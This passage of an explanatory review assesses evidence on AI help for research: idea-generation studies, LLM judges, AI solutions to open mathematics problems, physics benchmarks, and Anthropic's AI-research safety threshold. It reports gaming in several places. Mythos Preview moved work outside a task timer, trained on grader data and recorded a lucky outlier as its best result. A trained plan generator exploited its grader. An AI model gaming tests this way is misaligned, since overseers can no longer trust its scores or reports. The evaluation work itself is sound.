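If reviewers pay little attention to feasibility, their favourite ideas may disappoint in practice. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not reveal whether a human or an AI had written them. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results in short papers. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

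| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be chance. It is statistically significant on some measures if each review is counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead.

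Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals had impressed reviewers by including large studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. This happened in six projects, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

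How the AI ideas were chosen may also have contributed. The agent, and sometimes one of the authors, picked the most promising of about 200 distinct ideas per topic, whereas each researcher submitted just one. Picking from a large pool favours ideas that look better than they are, so their scores can fall further.

Reviewers' scores for the proposals were only weakly correlated with reviewers' scores for the finished work, and AI ideas that had seemed more exciting at first even tended to seem less exciting after the experiments. This result may not hold in other fields, or for models much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later scores are also opinions, and a project with a low score might still have taught somebody something.

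### Rating whole research plans

A scientist who already has a question may want help planning how to answer it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to write research plans. Another AI model extracted research goals from published papers and lists of features that a good plan should have. Qwen3-30B wrote plans for these goals, and an unchanged copy graded them against the lists.

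The team then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. Its plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original model's. They also did better on soundness and on meeting the stated requirements, but won only 43.7% of comparisons on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan, and 36.4% on feasibility. The training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated.

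All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, choosing the trained model's plan for 31 and the original model's for 2. If each expert had independently chosen the trained model's plan with a 70% probability, regardless of the goal, all three would have chosen the trained model's plan for about 34 goals and the original's for about 3. Their choices are therefore good evidence that the trained model's plans look better on average, but little evidence that experts can agree on which goals it has the better plan for.

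In 73.4% of comparisons, the experts thought that the trained model's plan would lead to better results. But nobody carried out the plans, and this kind of forecast proved unreliable for the AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues. Both plans in each comparison also came from AI models, so the result shows that training helped, but not whether a researcher would do better with either plan than without one.

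### Replacing the experts with language models

Carrying out ideas is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, a project of average length cost about $2,700, not counting the cost of computing and reviews. Developers who want to evaluate thousands of ideas therefore often use an LLM judge.

Bao and colleagues gave three such judges the same scales as the scientists. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, while the judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use the extremes barely helped.

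Two of the AI judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated both AI hypotheses and the authors' own, and gave the AI ones much higher scores for novelty. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues see this as a sign that AI judges are too optimistic about AI ideas. But no scientist in the study rated both kinds, so the study cannot show how far the judges were wrong. The blind human reviewers in 2024 also rated AI ideas as more novel, but by only 0.8 points on a ten-point scale.

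Only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so it is also unclear how closely a second would have agreed with the first. In the 2024 study, the best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with one another (56.1%). Some of the LLM judges' apparent failure may therefore come from disagreement among the experts.

Their sensitivity to wording is harder to excuse, because a judge that reverses its verdict on the same pair of ideas must be wrong once, whichever idea is more novel. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested six judges on ideas from papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Each pair included an idea from a highly rated paper that reviewers had praised as original. The other idea came from either a poorly rated paper that reviewers had called unoriginal or Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version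 of the prompt included a sentence stating that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Without that sentence, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included an AI idea, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points.

More reasoning and access to related papers helped little. In one case, a judge first recognised a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading papers that covered each concept separately, it dismissed the same idea as a mere combination of existing concepts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence of a related weakness in AI reviewers, which concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

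To check their labels, Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs of human and AI ideas blind. The professor found the human idea more novel every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. This seems to contradict the 2024 result, but whether AI ideas look more novel than human ones depends heavily on which human ideas they are compared with. The human ideas here came from some of the best papers at a major conference, whereas most of those in the 2024 study were thought up quickly.

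### Training a model on expert preferences

Bao and colleagues also tried to build a better judge. They trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model, a model that learns to give higher scores to outputs that people prefer. It learned from pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, using the Bradley–Terry formula with one addition. The training loss, which measures how wrong the model is, was

loss = −log σ(Δ − λm).

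Here Δ is the model's score for the hypothesis the scientist preferred minus its score for the other one, m is the difference between the scientist's ratings, and λ sets how much that difference matters. Suppose a scientist rates two hypotheses 8 and 5 for novelty, and the model scores the first 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31 if λ is 0 and 2.13 if λ is 1, so with the higher λ, training pushes the model harder to widen the gap between its two scores.

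On new pairs of biology hypotheses, the reward model picked the one the scientist preferred 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For comparison, the team examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The reward model's higher figures do not show that it predicts a scientist's ratings better than a colleague could, because the tasks differ. The conference reviewers judged finished papers, mostly without knowing each other's views, while the reward model judged short hypotheses and received the scientist's own hypotheses as a guide to that person's perspective.

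The model still chose wrongly in about three out of ten pairs when judging novelty in biology. It learned from scientists who rated familiar hypotheses as more probable, and it reflects their present tastes, which Bao and colleagues say will need updating as fields change.

If developers use a reward model to train an idea generator, the generator may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this with research plans. After about 120 training steps, the copy of Qwen3-30B grading the plans kept giving higher scores, but a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rated the plans as better overall. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Developers who train an idea generator this way would need new ratings from scientists, and preferably some completed experiments, to know whether its ideas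 were still improving.

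## Unsolved research problems as tests

A problem that experts have failed to solve can be a stronger test of an AI system than their opinion of its ideas. Nobody has published the answer, so the system can't have memorised it, and a correct solution adds to what the field knows. If the field adopts the solution, it is an accepted contribution, but not necessarily uplift, because an AI system can settle a famous conjecture without speeding up anyone else's work.

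### From a problem to an accepted result

Most of the clear cases come from mathematics. To use an open problem as a test there, people have to get through six steps:

1. fix exactly what would count as a solution
2. obtain an answer from the AI system
3. check that the answer is correct
4. check that it is new
5. work out how much came from the AI system, its users and earlier work
6. judge how much it matters

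A proof checker settles only the third step. The program Lean, for example, accepts a proof in its formal language only if every line follows from the axioms, earlier lines or openly assumed results. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and Lean cannot check whether somebody solved the problem years ago. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's many problems, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Liu recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

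### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an AI system solved a much harder Erdős problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better in 1946 by shrinking the grid. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, most points have 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, which gives about 8n pairs. Other numbers are the sum of two squares in even more ways, and using them for larger grids makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

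An internal OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. His grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Erdős kept that number system and used more and more primes to build numbers like 65, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof. If f measures the size of the number system, the construction has at most A^f points and at least ½B^f unit distances, where A and B stay the same as f grows. So n points have at least ½n^(log B / log A) unit distances. With A = 100 and B = 110, for instance, the exponent would stay at about 1.02 as n grows, which the conjecture rules out. Most of the work is finding a sequence of number systems for which B is larger than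 A.

In one explicit example, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

The first two steps were straightforward. The conjecture had been stated precisely for decades, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the proof in one go, and people then used OpenAI's coding system to improve the exposition.

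Checking the proof was also fairly easy. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang says that checking went smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines. The Lean version assumes two older theorems, so people compared their statements with the original papers by hand.

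The proof's novelty is harder to judge. The theorem was new, but Alon and colleagues trace the proof's main ideas to earlier work in number theory, some of which the AI's paper did not cite properly. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that colleagues would assume a human who left out those references had found the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model trained on the literature, because it may have seen the ideas there.

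The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit. Sawin explains that specialists had missed it because the natural first attempt, replacing the Gaussian integers with one other number system, gives the same growth rate that Erdős had found. Nothing in that result suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Most people also believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample.

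Timothy Gowers says he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, not proved it as he had first thought. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a program might find a counterexample by trying many things. Thomas Bloom says, with some reservations, that the result teaches mathematicians something about geometry. It shows that number theory matters more there than they had suspected, but it brings no new geometric tools.

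Gowers also suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of the hints an expert would need and t is the time the expert would then take to finish the proof. The first term is 2^k because an expert with no hints could try every sequence of k bits. The hint "look for a counterexample" is only one bit, although it counts for more when everyone believes the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the AI's proof needs fairly few hints. Wood similarly believes that the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but without the AI's proof nobody had a reason to do so.

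Other mathematicians took up the problem within days. Senger (2026) published stalled work from 2015 to 2021 in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* because interest in the problem had revived. The true exponent is still known only to lie between 1.014 and 4/3.

### Other open problems

In September 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that this solves the Millennium Prize problem as written, but not the version many experts have in mind, without the force. According to Liu, experts find the version with a force less interesting and had expected it to be much easier. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge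 posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the version without a force.

There was also a dispute over credit. Buckmaster had questioned whether OpenAI's September proof drew on his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denied that it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company later credited the two for concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

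Other researchers had raised a similar concern about ten results OpenAI released in August. Liu reports that they thought key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. All ten results came with Lean certificates, which verify that a proof is correct but can't show where its ideas came from.

The Jacobian conjecture shows that verifying a result does little to establish its importance. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map never sends two points to the same place if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions found with the company's Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check it by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, and a proof checker confirmed it within a day. But experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample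 leaves open.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It has about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. According to Liu, he and Buckmaster posted their Navier–Stokes proof the same day with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but without its numerical part. Lean can verify that such proofs are correct, but mathematicians still need to understand 17 million lines before they can use the ideas elsewhere.

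A new theorem also doesn't have to involve a new method. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts the methods in a large October release of AI mathematics into new devices and combinations of known ones. The devices it counts as new include a way of studying atoms by conditioning on blurred observations of their electrons' positions, but a result about fluids that can carry out any computation combines three known constructions.

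### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI designed its set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, to settle as many of these steps as possible in advance. Working mathematicians propose problems, and an editorial board of three, including Bloom and Litt, decides which are notable enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists four tiers. A problem in the lowest tier, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The higher tiers are solid results, major advances and breakthroughs, the last being results that most mathematicians in any field would want to hear about.

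Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a table of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A verifier only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2^446,224 possible tables, far too many to search. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on similar problems with known solutions, and a mathematician confirms any solution before it counts.

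Epoch AI gives the leading models four attempts at each problem and removes a problem from the test once someone solves it. It thinks 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect system might not solve them all.

The set had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. In August Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people had found with Claude. A day earlier it had credited humans with a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because the solvers could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI changed this policy in September, according to its *FrontierMath* page. It now labels a problem "human + AI" if people solved it by actively directing an AI system and probably could not have solved it otherwise. For a simple count, it suggests treating these as AI solutions. A joint result that used to count as human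 can therefore now count as AI, without any new information about how the solvers worked.

Epoch AI has also removed problems after AI solved them. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announces the solution of a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, who proposed the problem, had published the conjecture with a colleague in 2019, and several later attempts to solve it had failed. In July 2026 Epoch AI dropped the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. A conjecture from 2019 does fall short of the ten-year minimum, but dropping it only after AI solved it looks like changing the standard. Epoch AI would have had a stronger case if it had applied the rule earlier.

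### Unpublished research as an intermediate test

Open problems are hard to use as tests because nobody knows which ones can be solved yet. Problems from unpublished research avoid this, since an expert has already solved them but a model can't have read the solution. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a challenge made up of ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current work. Liu reports that experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's proofs correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

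Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reports a similar test on an unpublished machine-learning task. The model rediscovered four of the researchers' five insights. Rediscovery is fairly easy to grade because the researchers know what to look for, but a grader who looks only for those five would give no credit for a sixth that the researchers had missed.

*TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), is a larger test of this kind, with 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors wrote their problems by changing some detail of one they had already solved in a paper. One problem is to find when the entropy of the radiation from a black string, a relative of a black hole, stops growing. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions of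 spacetime, and the new problem has four. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

The team asked for numerical answers so that a grader would not have to decide whether two formulas are equal. The models could search the web and write programs. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access both got 46, so the models have evidently memorized much of the physics literature. Each model attempted the problems only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

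Several more of Astra's answers at first seemed wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. The experts found these errors when they looked again, and Astra had been right in every such case. As in the Yale audit of physics benchmarks, rechecking the solutions that Astra disagreed with cannot reveal a mistake that Astra and an expert both made, so the score may still be slightly too high. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

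Astra failed only once, on an inverse problem, where the model must find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either.

### Open problems in physics

A month before *TheoPhysEval*, Ansari and colleagues, the Yale team behind the corrected physics benchmarks, had reported a very different result. They gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded in mathematics. The agents fully solved none of them and made much less progress than such agents had made in mathematics.

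Both results can be true. Chandra and colleagues explain that a well-defined calculation comes late in physics research. Someone first has to ask a good question about a theory, turn it into a calculation and, if that proves too hard, find an easier question that is still interesting. In their experience, AI agents are not good at changing direction in this way.

The Yale result is also weaker evidence than it seems. AI systems fail at most of the open mathematics problems they try, so a few failures in physics are not surprising. If agents could solve one in ten open physics problems, they would still solve none out of five 59% of the time.

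*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on work that falls between a calculation and an open problem. Its 56 tasks come from research that 42 physicists had done themselves. An agent gets only brief instructions, like those a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are right and its paper meets every criterion that the task's author considers essential.

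| Model | Correct calculations in *TheoPhysEval* | Correct numbers in *FrontierPhysics* | Full passes in *FrontierPhysics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |

These are the two best models on both tests. The projects had taken the physicists about 270 days on average, so an agent that ran out of ideas after ten hours might have done better with more time. But when physicists read 143 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra, they found few plain mistakes in physics. In 48% of the failures, the reasoning was not rigorous enough, as when an agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result itself. In 34%, the agent lacked an expert's sense of what mattered, such as which source of error dominates an experiment.

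The reviewers also found that nine of the 168 attempts had been failed unfairly. Counting those as passes raised Astra's pass rate in that set of runs from 14.9% to 20.2%. An AI model graded the papers, but it gave the physicists' own papers an average of 96.2%, so a good paper could evidently pass.

### Checkable problems and missing failures

The mathematical successes come from a special set of problems. Epoch AI says that its need for verifiers favours problems that ask for a concrete object, and that AI may be especially good at these. Often a verifier can confirm only one of the possible answers. For example, it could confirm a Hadamard matrix of order 668, but not that no such matrix exists. Even the unit distance disproof would be hard to check this way, because no finite set of points can refute a claim about all large n. A high success rate on checkable problems may therefore give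 mathematicians little evidence that AI can answer questions that call for a new theory.

Companies also tend to announce successes without the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, calls its results "a selection". An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compares this to announcing a lottery win of 20,000 euros without saying whether the winner spent 20 euros on tickets or 5,000. The unreported failures affect how useful the system would be to someone with a particular problem to solve, though not whether a proof is correct.

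The available success rates vary a lot. Liu reports that in a study of 700 Erdős problems, Aletheia solved four open problems without help, or 0.6%. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen.

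Experts also lose time on failures that look like successes. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Suppose a system solves 1% of the problems it tries and writes a convincing but wrong proof for another 20%. A convincing proof from this system then has only about a 5% chance of being right. If the proof were formal, a mathematician could use Lean to check it.

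Epoch AI has a separate test, FrontierMath Erdős, that counts failures. It gives each model the same 68 open problems and a default budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI has published the code. Models have to write their proofs in a formal language, so a model that found a correct argument but could not translate it would fail. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its other set of open problems in June 2026.

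People chose nearly all of these problems. Litt observes that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from working through lists of problems that others wrote. Chandra and colleagues find that AI agents asked for new physics problems dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting, though they stress that this is only their impression. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking questions soon. No verifier can check whether a question is worth asking. Researchers could have AI systems propose problems and count, years later, how many led to further work, but by then newer systems would have replaced those tested.

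## Usefulness to researchers as a threshold in AI safety policies

Whether an AI system helps researchers can also affect what its developer has to do. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that include a capability threshold for AI research, which is a level of ability at which the policy requires further analysis or safeguards. Anthropic has published a lot about how it applies its threshold, and has reworded it several times as its models improved.

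### Why automated AI research has a threshold

AI companies use their models to build better ones. If a model takes over enough of that work, its successor may arrive sooner and take over even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control over them. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

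Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) applies the threshold to any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. In practice Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it expects to suit current models best and finds easier to assess. It wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme, so it has to judge from indirect signs how close a model is to starting such a loop.

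### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated research tasks to test whether a model had crossed the threshold. A model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up AI research, so the company could conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold. Passing them was much weaker evidence that a model had crossed it, because research also involves choosing questions, noticing mistakes and working on vague problems for weeks.

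In one task, a model must speed up a program for AI chips. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with forty. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 190-fold with the standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental version. Claude Mythos Preview reached 399-fold two months later. Mythos Preview passed the eight-hour mark on every task that had one, and the forty-hour mark on two tasks out of three.

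Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview concludes that the suite no longer provides evidence that a model is below the threshold. The model also cheated in some attempts. In a task to speed up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the work into a function that the timer did not cover. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader used and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores.

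### Asking the staff

Until February 2026, a model would cross Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. As models saturated the tests, Anthropic relied increasingly on the judgment of people who worked with such researchers. In September 2025, none of the seven staff members it surveyed thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fully automate a junior researcher's job.

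Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6. The *Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of them believed the model could do the job with current or near-future software around it. The card's next paragraph says that some respondents thought it already could, given sufficiently powerful software. The two statements are compatible only if "near-future" excludes the software those respondents had in mind.

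In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review examines how Anthropic had used this survey, and draws on the survey questions and other unpublished material. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

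Suppose all 16 respondents had put the chance of the model meeting the threshold by the summer at 40%. They would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording was also leading. The survey's title included the safety level in question, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers the wording and the small sample minor problems. It is more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether staff can judge such things at all, since its own trial with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

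Five of the 16 had initially given an answer higher than "under 50%". Anthropic wrote to them and reported that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question, and the original report counted that person as a "no". METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

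Asking follow-up questions only of employees who gave high answers can bias a survey, even if the questions are polite. An employee who had misread the question and answered too low would have kept that answer, while those who had answered too high had a chance to correct it. The Yale audit of physics benchmarks had the same weakness because it looked for faulty questions only among those the model had failed.

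METR also pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously even if researchers kept their jobs. This could happen if AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research. Showing that a model cannot replace a junior researcher therefore doesn't rule out the danger that the threshold is meant to detect.

Still, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing.

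Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for cybersecurity work, so public experience can't provide the same reassurance about it. METR's review does not cover the model.

### From a survey to one officer's judgement

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

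These answers aren't comparable with the "none of 16" for Opus 4.6, because that figure came after the follow-up. Before the follow-up, 5 of 16 staff gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance of qualifying within three months, compared with 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. The share hardly changed, although Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. The samples are tiny, and the questions may have differed. Staff may also expect more of an entry-level researcher once they are used to a better model, in which case the survey would miss much of the improvement.

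Anthropic's decision rested mainly on a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic admits that, for this judgement, it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does so well on any task well defined enough to serve as a test.

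The company illustrated what the officer had seen by publishing some of the model's failures. Asked to speed up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. In another session, it wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors. It could correct each one when asked, but had not checked its claims before writing them.

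These are serious faults in a researcher, but Anthropic chose them from internal complaints to illustrate its point, so they do not show how often the model fails. Human researchers also make mistakes, and nobody compared a month of the model's work with a month of a new employee's.

Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. As with the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey, the checks could lower the estimate of what the model had done but not raise it.

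### Why a fourfold productivity gain need not double progress

Anthropic separately asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. The geometric mean averages ratios by multiplication, so reports of 2x and 8x average to 4x.

By then, the policy's threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain would speed up progress by less than a factor of two, and that reaching the threshold would take a gain about ten times as large. One reason is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas at scale. If they have four times as many ideas but the same number of chips, most of the extra ideas have to wait. Ideas also tend to become harder to find as a field advances.

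A simple way to describe this is with a constant elasticity, ε. When productivity rises by a factor u, progress speeds up by a factor

u^ε.

Anthropic did not publish its elasticity, ε, but its estimate implies a rough value. If doubling the speed of progress takes a 40-fold gain, then 40^ε = 2, so ε is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19).

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes both the fourfold gain and the claim that doubling would take a 40-fold gain. It points out that a fourfold gain could mean different things. AI could be as valuable as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could be as valuable as having four times as many employees, which is worth less because they cannot all work on the same step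 at once. Or the gain could mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Suppose an engineer spends half her week writing code and the other half in meetings and waiting for experiments. If AI makes her coding four times faster, the same work takes 62.5% of a week, so she gets through 1.6 times as much. She could honestly report a fourfold gain if she thinks only of the coding. She may also use AI for minor jobs she would otherwise have skipped, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

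Redwood Research's own guess is that AI was worth about as much to Anthropic as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast. To convert such a speed-up into progress, it uses a formula that can be written as

pace of progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + ⅓.

L is how many times faster the staff work, and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. The final third is the part of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If computing power stays the same, C is 1. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent for labour, and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well. The choice makes a big difference:

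| Exponent for labour | Pace of progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Speed-up of staff needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7-fold |

With an exponent of 0.7, a true fourfold speed-up would already have doubled progress. Even with an exponent of 0.3, progress would double with about half of the 40-fold gain that Anthropic's estimate implies. But if AI made the staff only 1.55 times as fast, as Redwood Research guesses, the main formula puts progress at about 1.2 times its usual pace. On those figures, Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview had not doubled progress, but for the wrong reason. Redwood Research sees a much smaller productivity gain than Anthropic described, with a stronger effect on progress.

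The disagreement matters because if Redwood Research came to believe in a true fourfold speed-up, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. It asks Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people spent answering it and explain the model behind the 40-fold figure. METR wants a larger sample, but Redwood would prefer the views of employees who have thought hard about what "productivity" means here, even if they are not typical.

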